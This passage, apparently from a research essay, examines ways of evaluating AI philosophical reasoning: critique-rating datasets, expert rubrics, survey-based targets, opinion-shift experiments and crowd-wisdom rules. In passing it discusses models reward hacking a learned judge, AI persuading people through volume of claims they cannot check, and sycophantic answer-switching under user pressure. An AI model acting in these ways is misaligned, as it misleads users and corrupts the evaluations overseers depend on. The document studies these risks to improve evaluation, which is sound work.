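Qwen might have just learned to rate critiques lower when they sound like a language model wrote them. Cooper and colleagues had warned about this shortcut, because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and the long ones by Cooper's team are almost always strong. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorized phrases, but it could still be relying on other superficial features that survive rewording.

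The next step would be to train models to write arguments, using such a judge's ratings as the reward. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem, with models exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Even if the judge has learned to reject the fluent nonsense that models write today, it hasn't been tested on new kinds that this training could produce.

### Six people from one circle

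A score on LMCA mostly measures agreement with Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version. She, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and have spent many hours discussing how to apply the rubric. They are not a representative sample of philosophers, though they may be excellent judges.

If the six raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the raters would provide as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The agreement test can't measure it, because raters who make the same mistake also agree. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

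Outsiders could have one-boxers and two-boxers grade the same critiques and check whether they agree across the camps as well as within them. This would require the team's permission to use the dataset, which is not public. The team first offered access in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, when it was willing to share about half of the critiques, mainly with people or organizations it already knew.

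### Where conclusions get back in

The third disagreement that remained after discussion was about whether poverty makes people less free. The position is that it does not, because only other people's active interference can restrict freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removed at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree.

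Cooper gave this critique a strength of 0.30, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.83. The critique is an intuition pump, an example designed to draw out a particular intuition, and it works only on people who have that intuition. Under the rubric, raters combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's. But people who find the example compelling are probably more likely to reject the position, so their grades will partly reflect their conclusions.

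Background knowledge causes a similar problem. One position in the dataset compares selecting a deaf embryo to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and choosing one embryo over another does not make the resulting child worse off. Many people find this view attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against it. A rater who considers only the critique's initial appeal will give it a fairly high mark. A rater who follows the debate further will give it a lower mark, but will have started to do the philosophy that the method was supposed to avoid.

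Newcomb's problem would produce both easy and hard cases. Suppose an essay recommends one box, and a critique replies only that the boxes have already been filled. Every one-boxer has already considered this, so both camps should grade the critique low. If the critique instead uses Nozick's case of the man who may have a fatal gene, two-boxers may think it almost refutes the essay. One-boxers can agree that it is relevant, clear and central, but they will think it less successful, since otherwise they would have changed their minds. The camps should therefore agree closely on centrality and clarity, but less closely on strength, the criterion that matters most for the overall score.

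Cooper and colleagues found that differing interpretations caused far more trouble than conflicting intuitions or disagreement about conclusions. This is encouraging, although raters with similar views would have had fewer conclusions to disagree about.

### Checklists written by philosophers

An evaluator can have experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain, instead of having them grade each answer. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for moral dilemmas. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require an answer to identify a relevant consideration or explain a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list for each scenario, and a language model then checks answers against it.

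This method draws on many more experts than LMCA does, and they agreed well about its application. Two experts independently judged whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement is much lower for verdicts on moral dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 dilemmas from a collection that *MoReBench* also draws on. Two of them chose the same action 65 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time by chance, so their kappa was (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. On what would benefit the person described in the dilemma, the three annotators' kappa was 0.92. The studies used different people and tasks, but their results fit the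 idea that people agree more on narrower questions.

The 0.75 shows only that experts agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, not that they would have chosen the same criteria. *MoReBench* doesn't measure how similar two independent lists of criteria would be, because the second expert edited an existing list instead of writing a new one.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the philosophers' rubrics are flawed. They judged that 44 percent of them break the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and rewriting those rubrics raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Rubrics written by leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed, compared with about 70 percent for the same models' ordinary answers. The models' rubrics also contained more considerations missing from the philosophers' rubrics than the reverse.

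Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality better than the benchmark suggests. This conclusion needs some caution because small models wrote rubrics almost as well as large ones. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are about as good as large ones at identifying moral considerations, or this measure is too lenient to show the difference. Even so, the 18-point change is a serious problem for anyone who treats a *MoReBench* score as a measure of ability, since the models' answers were the same before and after.

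Checklists also tend to reward longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* reports a second score that corrects for length. LMCA avoids this problem because adding weak objections to a critique should not increase its strength. But LMCA covers only criticism, while *MoReBench* can grade a whole piece of moral advice.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with professional philosophers and other people on five tasks, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them and noticing missing information. They suspect that existing tests overestimate models by removing irrelevant details in advance, so that a model never has to work out which details matter. An essay prompt that already names the two standard arguments about Newcomb's problem could overestimate models in the same way.

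### Good arguments on both sides

A fair grader should give equally good essays equal marks, whichever side they take. *MoReBench* tested its rubrics by having experts write strong answers defending opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. One group of answers averaged 0.53 and the other 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This test could have missed a large bias. The first group argued for a randomly assigned conclusion in each dilemma, and the second group argued for the opposite one. If every rubric strongly favored one of the two conclusions, each group would still have argued for the favored one about half the time, so their average scores would have been similar. To find such a bias, researchers would have to check whether the scores of opposing answers to the same dilemma differ more than the scores of two equally good answers on the same side.

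If the rubrics are fair, an evaluator can't use them to choose between the conclusions. Cooper and colleagues believe that evaluating arguments still helps make progress on conclusions, because people typically reach their views by considering arguments. The strength and centrality scores even look like instructions for updating a belief. A product of 0.5 means that a reader who was fully convinced of a position should now be only 50 percent confident in it.

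But an evaluator can't combine these grades into a verdict. Suppose the best critique of an essay for one box scores 0.5 and the best critique of an essay for two boxes scores 0.4. The remaining confidence would be 50 percent in one-boxing and 60 percent in two-boxing, which is impossible if exactly one of them is right. The figures conflict because each is for a reader who started out fully convinced of that essay's conclusion. Critiques of the same essay are also hard to combine, because two that each score 0.5 would leave 25 percent of the original confidence if they made independent points, but 50 percent if they made the same point in different words. And refuting an essay doesn't refute its conclusion, which a better essay might support.

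Argument grades are more decisive when graders who started on opposite sides agree that one side's arguments have all been refuted by its opponents' objections. That hasn't happened with Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists know the standard objections to their own position and can usually explain why the other side finds those objections persuasive, but about a fifth of decision theorists still take one box.

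## How a fixed target affects philosophical progress

Training an AI to match the reference distribution penalizes it for views that few philosophers hold yet. The penalty applies even if the AI has found a decisive new argument, because the distribution records what philosophers thought before they heard it.

### A good argument with a bad score

Suppose a question has two possible answers and 40 percent of experts hold the true one. A new argument then justifies 90 percent confidence in the true answer. One AI accepts the argument, while another copies the experts. The table gives their losses in bits under the logarithmic score.

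| AI's confidence in the true answer | Loss against the experts | Loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, accepting the argument | 2.05 | 0.15 |
| 40%, copying the experts | 0.97 | 1.32 |

When scored against the experts' answers, the AI that accepts the argument has a loss of −0.4 log₂ 0.9 − 0.6 log₂ 0.1, about 2.05 bits, mostly because 60 percent of the experts hold an answer to which it gave only a 10 percent probability. When scored against the truth, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits. An evaluator who knows only what experts think would therefore rank the AI with the better answer below the other AI, even though an evaluator who knows the truth would rank it above.

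An AI that accepts arguments justifying 90 percent confidence will still be wrong one time in ten, losing 3.32 bits each time. But over many such arguments, it would lose an average of 0.47 bits when scored against the truth, compared with 1.26 for an AI that keeps copying the experts.

Training an AI to match the distribution of expert opinion penalizes small departures only slightly but large ones heavily. If 40 percent of experts accept a view, raising the AI's confidence in it from 40 to 50 percent adds only 0.03 bits to its loss, while raising it to 90 percent adds 1.08. The second change is five times as large but adds 37 times as much loss. The training therefore teaches the AI to ignore any argument strong enough to change its confidence substantially.

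Evaluators could repeat the survey and update the target as experts come to accept the argument. But the AI with 90 percent confidence would not outscore one that stayed at 40 percent until about 69 percent of experts held the true answer. The more confident AI could never outscore one that copied each new survey, because no prediction scores better than the actual shares.

### How fast expert opinion moves

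Bourget and Chalmers compared how philosophers at about 100 leading departments answered the same 30 questions in 2009 and 2020. Raw percentages are a poor guide to the changes, partly because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to endorse several answers. Bourget and Chalmers therefore calculated each answer's relative strength, which is its support minus the average support for all the listed answers to that question. The "swing" is the change in relative strength between the two surveys.

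The table shows some of the swings in percentage points. The last column covers only people who answered both surveys.

| Answer | Comparable departments | Same people |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantism (the standards for "knowing" don't vary with context) | −7.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-classical logic | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| Contextualism (the standards do vary) | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| Some knowledge doesn't depend on experience | +4.3 | −1.5 |
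| Don't divert the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Two boxes in Newcomb's problem | +0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows show the largest swings away from and toward any answer at the comparable departments. Even these swings overstate how many philosophers adopted a new view. Support for non-classical logic, which rejects some standard rule of reasoning, rose only from 15.4 to 17.0 percent. Its swing comes mainly from the drop in support for classical logic, from 51.6 to 39.8 percent, while "other" grew by ten points.

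Among people who answered both surveys, most swings in opinion were under two points, which fits philosophers' reputation for rarely changing their minds. The views held in a department can change faster than its members change their minds, because departments hire new people. On whether any knowledge is independent of experience, departments and the people who answered twice moved in opposite directions. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much, though not all, of the difference between departments and individuals to younger faculty who had not taken the 2009 survey. A shift in the reference distribution is therefore weak evidence that an argument has persuaded anyone.

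Expert opinion would take about 47 years to move from 40 to 69 percent if it shifted as fast as it did toward non-classical logic. This is a rough extrapolation, and a very good argument might change opinion faster.

### Knowledge before and after Gettier

Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) worked faster. Gettier attacked the view that a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

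*The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (Dutant 2015) gives an example of the problem. A jury clears a defendant because of seemingly reliable testimony. The testimony is false, but the defendant happens to be innocent. The jurors' belief that the defendant is innocent is justified and true, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agree that Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. An encyclopedia entry already treated it as refuted in 1967.

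Nobody surveyed philosophers before Gettier's paper, so we have to reconstruct the target from what they wrote. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) traces how opinion changed. In 1949 the Oxford philosopher A. D. Woozley could still call it the "traditional view" that knowledge differs in kind from belief, and so is not a sort of belief. A target based on that view would have penalized an AI for defining knowledge as belief that meets further conditions. Woozley rejected the view and proposed such a definition, as A. J. Ayer had done in 1947.

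By 1952 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle saw "quite a vogue" for saying that to know something is to believe it truly and have reasons for it. A target set in 1962 would probably have rewarded an AI for giving this definition and penalized one that found Gettier's objection.

We can't be sure, because nobody knows how many philosophers accepted the definition in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls its supposed long acceptance a "convenient fiction". Dutant points out that Roderick Chisholm, one of Gettier's two main targets, first offered the definition as a suggestion, called it "common" in 1966 and was calling it "traditional" by 1977. But the definition was prominent. Verhaegh finds that Ayer, Woozley and Norman Malcolm, who all came close to proposing it, were among the most-cited authors in journal articles about knowledge between 1946 and 1962.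 If 60 percent of epistemologists had accepted the definition, an AI with 90 percent confidence in Gettier's conclusion would have lost the same 2.05 bits as the AI in the two-answer example.

A target from the 1940s might have matched Gettier's conclusion better than one from 1962. Traditionalists would also have denied that justified true belief is knowledge, but only because they thought knowledge was not a kind of belief. An evaluator who compared only verdicts could not have told that their reason differed from Gettier's.

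Examples like Gettier's had also long been in print. Plato discussed a jury that reaches a true verdict without knowledge. Bertrand Russell described someone who gets the right time from a stopped clock. Alexius Meinong imagined a man with a ringing in his ears who believes the doorbell is ringing when, by coincidence, it is. As Dutant notes, Plato and Russell used their cases to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge, without asking whether justified true belief is. An AI trained on the philosophy available in 1962 could have used such cases to argue that justified true belief is not enough either, but a distribution target would have given it no credit for doing so.

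Gettier's critics may still be right. Stephen Hetherington has argued since 1996 that Gettier failed to refute the definition, although Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* reports that this work has had less impact than one might expect. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 23.6 percent of respondents to the question still favored justified true belief. If the critics are right, the 1962 target was better than its replacement. The case shows that a fixed target would have penalized an argument that most specialists came to accept, but not that it would have penalized a true conclusion.

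The 23.6 percent figure also shows how far the profession as a whole can lag behind its specialists. An AI that matched the survey today would put nearly a quarter of its confidence in a definition that almost all epistemologists reject.

### When philosophers rely on the AI

Unlike philosophers before Gettier, some philosophers now use AI in their research. Daniel Kaufman complains in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that so many colleagues sympathize with the practice. If philosophers rely on an AI trained to match the results of the last survey, their answers to the next one may partly repeat those results.

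A simple model shows how this could slow progress. Let a be the share of philosophers who would hold the true answer if they considered only the arguments. Let q be the probability that the AI gives to that answer, and w the weight that philosophers put on the AI. Then

share in the next survey = (1 − w)a + wq

Suppose the true answer starts with 40 percent support, the arguments alone would bring it to 80 percent, and philosophers give the AI half the weight.

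| What the AI does | Support for the true answer in successive surveys |
|---|---|
| Keeps matching the original survey | 40%, 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Matches each new survey | 40%, 60%, 70%, 75% |
| Always gives the most popular answer | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% |

If the AI keeps matching the original survey, opinion stops halfway to 80 percent. Updating the target lets opinion eventually get close to it, but this could take a long time because the last two surveys were eleven years apart. An AI that always gives the most popular answer keeps the true answer in the minority forever.

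This argument is about what could happen, and the values in the example are made up. Some of the steps are supported by evidence, but most of that evidence comes from outside philosophy. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews studies in which language models produced less varied text than people do, and a narrower set of claims than a basic web search. The cause these studies identify most consistently is post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Other studies in the review found that using models makes people's output more alike. Peter and colleagues think these findings suggest a feedback loop, although their own experiments are about proposals for addressing climate change. They note that narrowing isn't bad in itself, since it can come from removing inaccurate or toxic answers.

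In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel worries that presuppositions hidden in a text's wording can slip into a reader's thinking. Checking whether an AI's sentence expresses one's own view also takes less effort than writing the sentence, so philosophers who use AI can easily accept a word that is only approximately right. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements. To test it, researchers would have to check whether using AI changes philosophers' survey answers.

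The weight w could also be small. Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions, and academic philosophers build careers on disagreeing with one another. An AI that explained new arguments well might even help opinions change faster. The danger comes from combining heavy reliance on AI with a training target made up of old opinions.

Even a moderate influence of AI models on philosophers would make later surveys less informative, because philosophers who consult the same model may come to share its mistakes. If the average correlation between philosophers' errors rose from 0.1 to 0.3, a panel of 1,000 would be equivalent to about three independent experts instead of about ten.

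### Keeping the target without freezing opinion

A developer can avoid penalizing good new arguments by treating a large divergence only as a sign that an answer needs checking. The distribution then serves as a minimum standard that an AI may fall below only if it has a good explanation. If the threshold were half a bit, reviewers would question the AI in the two-answer example, whose 90 percent confidence diverges by 1.08 bits. They would not penalize it if they found its argument convincing, but an AI that had reached 90 percent because of a quirk in its training would have no such argument.

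Gettier's objection would probably have passed this test, because it was short and readers could check its examples against their own judgment. Reviewers might wrongly reject a longer argument that relied on unfamiliar ideas. They might also accept a bad argument, especially if developers trained the AI on the reviewers' decisions and it learned to write persuasive excuses.

Another weakness of the floor is that it requires arguments only when the AI disagrees with the experts. An AI that copied the experts without understanding their reasons would never have to explain itself. Developers could reduce this problem by also asking for arguments in a random sample of cases where the AI agrees.

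Another solution is to use the distribution only to score the AI's reports of expert opinion. In the example, the AI would report that 40 percent of experts hold the true answer and, separately, that it is 90 percent confident in that answer. Reviewers would judge its confidence by the argument. A student who wants to know what philosophers think can use the first figure, but a researcher trying to make progress on the question also needs the second and the argument for it.

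### Progress as understanding

Defenders of a fixed target can also reply that philosophical progress doesn't have to change anyone's verdict. The 2020 survey asked which aim of philosophy is most important and let respondents choose more than one:

- understanding: 55.8 percent
- truth or knowledge: 42.2 percent
- wisdom: 31.2 percent
- goodness or justice: 22.7 percent
- happiness: 12.6 percent

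Understanding was also a more common choice than truth or knowledge among respondents who chose a single aim, by 29.6 to 17.7 percent. Asked whether there is philosophical progress, 41.7 percent of respondents said a lot, 46.6 percent said a little and only 3.8 percent said none. It is awkward to treat the experts' current views as a permanent target when most of the experts expect philosophy to improve, though their answers don't prove that it makes progress.

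If progress consists mainly in understanding, stable percentages don't show that a debate has stalled. Support for taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem barely changed between 2009 and 2020, but philosophers may still have learned more about what each choice commits them to. A commenter on Leiter Reports suggests that philosophy accumulates "results" of this kind, such as knowing which arguments fail and why. Gettier's paper is an example. In the 2020 survey, 32.2 percent favored some analysis of knowledge other than justified true belief, and 30.6 percent thought that knowledge has no analysis. Although the profession has not agreed on a replacement, it understands the original definition much better than it did in 1962.

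Kaufman goes further and argues that philosophical disagreements will never lead to a "pile of truths", because philosophy is more like literature than science. Another commenter attributes the apparent lack of progress to a selection effect. Whether matter is made of atoms was once a philosophical question, but it moved to physics as people made progress on it. Surveys of philosophers therefore mostly cover unsettled questions, which makes expert opinion look more static than it has been over the centuries.

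An AI trained on the distribution of experts' verdicts could still contribute to understanding, because the target doesn't limit which arguments it can describe. It could explain Gettier's objection perfectly while giving the same probability as before to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. But people who understand a good objection usually become less confident in the view it refutes. Anyone who asked this AI what to believe would get the answer that experts preferred before they heard the objection.

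## Signals that allow expert opinion to change

A philosopher who reads a good new argument from an AI may change their mind. An evaluator can measure that change and reward the AI for it, instead of penalizing the AI for departing from the last survey of expert opinion.

### Measuring opinion shift

Opinion shift is the change that reading an argument causes in experts' views, measured against experts who did not read it. Suppose an AI writes a new argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An evaluator asks 1,200 philosophers how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that one-boxing is right, then assigns them at random to three groups. One group reads the AI's essay, another reads the best human essay for one-boxing, and the third reads neither. Everyone then answers again. The average answers might look like this:

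| Group | Before | After | Shift relative to the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's essay | 45 | 53 | +7 |
| Best human essay | 45 | 50 | +4 |
| Neither | 45 | 46 | |

The philosophers who read nothing moved one point toward one-boxing, perhaps because the first questionnaire made them think about the problem again, so the evaluator subtracts that point from the other groups' shifts. The human essay provides a baseline for how much any good case for one-boxing moves these readers. The AI's essay moved its readers three points more than the human essay did.

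If philosophers' answers have a standard deviation of 35 points, the evaluator needs about 2,100 philosophers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point gap. Asking everyone the same question beforehand reduces this to about 400 per group if people's two answers correlate at 0.9. Three groups would still require about 1,200 philosophers, more than the 1,071 who answered the question about Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

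The more serious difficulty is that a skillful writer can move readers toward a false conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose which British policy issues to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash bonuses. In text conversations with online survey participants, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something else. The AIs moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then got to practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

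The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

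Philosophers reading about Newcomb's problem should be harder to fool than members of the public discussing policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, though it only fell from 7.0 to 5.4 points. An essay on decision theory contains few claims that anyone could look up, so the nearest equivalent of the AI's stream of facts would be a long list of considerations, and thirty mediocre ones in favor of taking one box might move readers further than one decisive argument.

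### Controls for persuasion

A word limit for both essays would remove the advantage of volume. Skill is harder to equalize, but the evaluator can estimate its effect by having the same AI argue the other side. Say its essay for one box moves readers seven points toward one-boxing and its essay for two boxes moves other readers three points toward two-boxing. If the AI's skill adds the same amount, s, to both shifts, and the merits add m to one and subtract m from the other, then

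s + m = 7 and s − m = 3

so s is 5 and m is 2. Most of the seven points came from what the AI could have done for either side.

The remaining two points still might not reflect merit. Philosophers already know the dominance argument well, so they may have had less to learn from the case for two boxes. The AI may also argue more persuasively for the side it already favors, as the models in Carro and colleagues' debates did.

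A delayed follow-up shows how much of the shift lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An evaluator who tested philosophers only on the day they read an essay could badly overestimate its lasting influence. But a lasting change doesn't prove that the argument was good, since people can remember bad arguments and forget good ones. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so waiting would not have removed its advantage.

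The most informative control is probably a rebuttal, because opponents looking for mistakes can supply the scrutiny that participants in a 14-minute chat did not. After the readers answer a second time, the evaluator gives committed two-boxers a few weeks to write the best reply they can, perhaps with help from the same AI. A random half of the readers see the reply, and everyone answers once more. If the shift disappears among those who saw the reply, the essay probably depended on a mistake or omission that its opponents could point out.

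An argument that exploits a bias common to both camps could pass all of these tests. Its opponents wouldn't notice anything to rebut.

### Structured deliberation

Philosophers in these experiments read and answer alone. Evaluators could instead let them exchange reasons, so that each can learn from colleagues who noticed something they missed.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for forecasting, does this without a meeting. Panelists answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. An organizer sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, the panelists revise, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because panelists don't know who wrote what, a famous professor's reputation can't sway the others, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

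To evaluate the AI's essay, the organizer could ask the panelists whether the essay's central premise is true and anonymously include the AI's defense of the premise among their reasons. The validation signal would be the number of panelists who change their answer and cite that defense.

Agreement by itself is a poor signal. Suppose the panelists' confidence in the premise averages 40 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 30, and everyone moves halfway to the average in each round. After two rounds, the standard deviation is 7.5 and the panel looks close to consensus. But the average is still 40, and the panelists have learned only what the others think.

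Moving toward the average can be rational, and conciliationists would recommend it. But the evaluator could have calculated the average from the first round of answers, and the later rounds only make the answers less independent. This is presumably why some researchers have found that crowds become less accurate when their members can communicate, as Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports.

To separate the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure, the evaluator can run several panels and vary what they see between rounds. In this invented example, 40 percent of panelists accept the premise at first:

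| What panelists see between rounds | Share who accept the premise afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Only the number of panelists on each side | 33% |
| Only the reasons | 52% |
| Both | 45% |

The premise lost seven points when people saw the numbers alone, because some of the minority gave in, and gained 12 when they saw the reasons alone. An evaluator who ran only the usual version, with both, would see a gain of five points and underestimate the effect of the reasons. Testing the two separately is a better check than telling raters to change a grade only for reasons to do with the critique, as Cooper and colleagues did, because it doesn't depend on people knowing why they changed their minds.

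Showing panelists only reasons doesn't remove rhetoric, though. The organizer also has a lot of influence, since a summary can make one side's reasons sound better than they were. If an AI writes the summaries, the panel faces the same persuasive writer that the evaluator was trying to test. Panelists who are tired of being in the minority may also drop out, which raises agreement among those who remain without changing anybody's mind.

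### Asking experts to predict one another

Experts who know something that most of their colleagues don't will be outvoted, but they can often predict this. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use such predictions to recover the right answer. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess about how everyone else will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

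One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no presumably knew that the capital is Harrisburg and that few others would know this. On average, people therefore predicted a higher share of "yes" answers than there actually was, which made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

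A model with two possible worlds explains why this works. Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, so their average prediction of the yes vote falls between 60 and 90 percent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 percent say yes, which is fewer than predicted. A majority says yes in both worlds, so the vote alone can't distinguish them.

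Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting, and on state capitals it made 48 percent fewer. It also did well at pricing art. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call any particular work expensive. The average professional correctly judged a $100,000 work to be worth more than $30,000 about 30 percent of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. A panel of philosophers who all learned the same presumption in graduate school might make the same mistake.

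Philosophers have already made the predictions needed to try the rule. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports that the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, came with a "metasurvey" in which 216 philosophers from the surveyed departments guessed how their colleagues had answered. Individual guesses were off by about 15 percentage points on average. On four questions, the group expected the wrong answer to be the most popular. For example, it expected 68 percent to hold that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46 percent did.

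The metasurvey's results on whether the mind is physical, like its other figures, exclude "other" answers. Philosophers greatly underestimated how common those answers were.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Non-physicalism | 27.6% | 32.4% |

Physicalists outnumber their opponents by two to one, but non-physicalism is more popular than philosophers predicted. The rule therefore selects non-physicalism.

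The surprisingly popular answer matches the majority's on 14 of the survey's 21 questions with two listed answers. The rule clearly overturns the majority on only two, physicalism and empiricism. On the other five, the prediction was within 1.2 points of the result. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the prediction for two boxes was 60.0 percent and the result was 59.6 percent, so the rule favors one box, but by a margin far too small to be meaningful.

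An evaluator should conclude that physicalism is false only if philosophers' predictions have the same source as the predictions about Philadelphia. Under the two-worlds model, respondents know roughly how many people would accept an answer if it were true and how many would accept it if it were false. People can have some idea of these numbers for state capitals, because they know how facts about capitals spread. It is hard to believe that philosophers know what share of the profession would be physicalists if physicalism were false.

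The model also assumes that each person has private evidence that is independent of everyone else's once the truth is fixed. The people who knew about Harrisburg had a fact that the others lacked, but non-physicalists have mostly read the same papers as physicalists and weigh them differently. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, and that this evidence may be misleading.

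Another, more ordinary explanation for the wrong predictions is that philosophers' impressions of their profession are out of date. In the metasurvey, younger philosophers tended to predict more accurately, with a correlation of 0.29 between accuracy and year of birth. If opinion had recently moved away from physicalism and many philosophers hadn't noticed, non-physicalism would be surprisingly popular whether or not it was true. The rule would then favor whichever view was becoming more popular.

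The rule's agreement with the majority on 14 questions also provides little support for those majorities. People who have no idea how others will answer tend to guess an even split, which makes any majority look surprisingly large. For example, philosophers expected exactly 50 percent to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and 71 percent did.

The rule suits questions about an essay better than questions about the mind. Suppose 30 percent of a panel finds a mistake in the AI's proof that evidential decision theory recommends one box. Those who found it might expect 25 percent of their colleagues to find it, while the rest expect 10 percent to report a mistake. The average prediction is 14.5 percent, so "there is a mistake" is surprisingly popular. The minority plausibly knows something the majority doesn't, as with Harrisburg, and the evaluator can ask them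 to point out the mistake.

A panelist who wanted one side to win could cheat by predicting an artificially low vote for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that Prelec published in 2004. It rewards accurate predictions, and it also pays for each answer according to

log (actual share / predicted share)

With base-2 logarithms and the metasurvey's averages, a non-physicalist would earn about 0.23 points for the answer and a physicalist would lose 0.10. (The real scheme averages the predictions slightly differently.) In a large group whose members reason as the model assumes, people earn the most by answering and predicting honestly if everyone else does too. Bourget and Chalmers considered a prize for the best predictor but decided against it because it might have encouraged people with no idea to guess (*On the Results of the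 PhilPapers Surveys*).

Expert panels are often too small for these methods. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the truth serum needs many respondents because it compares predictions with observed frequencies. With 20 philosophers, the margin of error on an evenly split vote is about 22 points, but the gap that overturned physicalism was under five. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) lists some of the versions economists have proposed for smaller groups.

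Philosophers who remember the last survey will repeat its figures when asked to predict their peers' answers, and no answer can then be surprisingly popular unless opinion has changed since. PhilPapers planned no metasurvey for 2020 because the results of the first survey had become well known. To avoid this problem, evaluators would have to ask about something new, such as an essay the AI has just written.

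Developers can also use the truth serum to train a model, using the model's own answers instead of a panel's. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question many times while a user pressed it toward one answer. In each response, the model also predicted how its other responses would divide, and the truth serum's score served as the reward. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 percent and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent. The training never used the correct answers.

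This could stop an AI from recommending one box to one-boxers and two boxes to two-boxers. But, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge, the reward depends on the model's beliefs rather than on the truth. Accuracy rose because the model could already answer most of the questions correctly but had been giving answers that matched the user's views. On Newcomb's problem, the same training would produce an AI that keeps to its view whether or not that view is correct.

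### Back-testing

An evaluator can use past changes in expert opinion instead of waiting for new ones. In back-testing, a model gets only material from before a certain date, and the evaluator checks whether it anticipates what came later.

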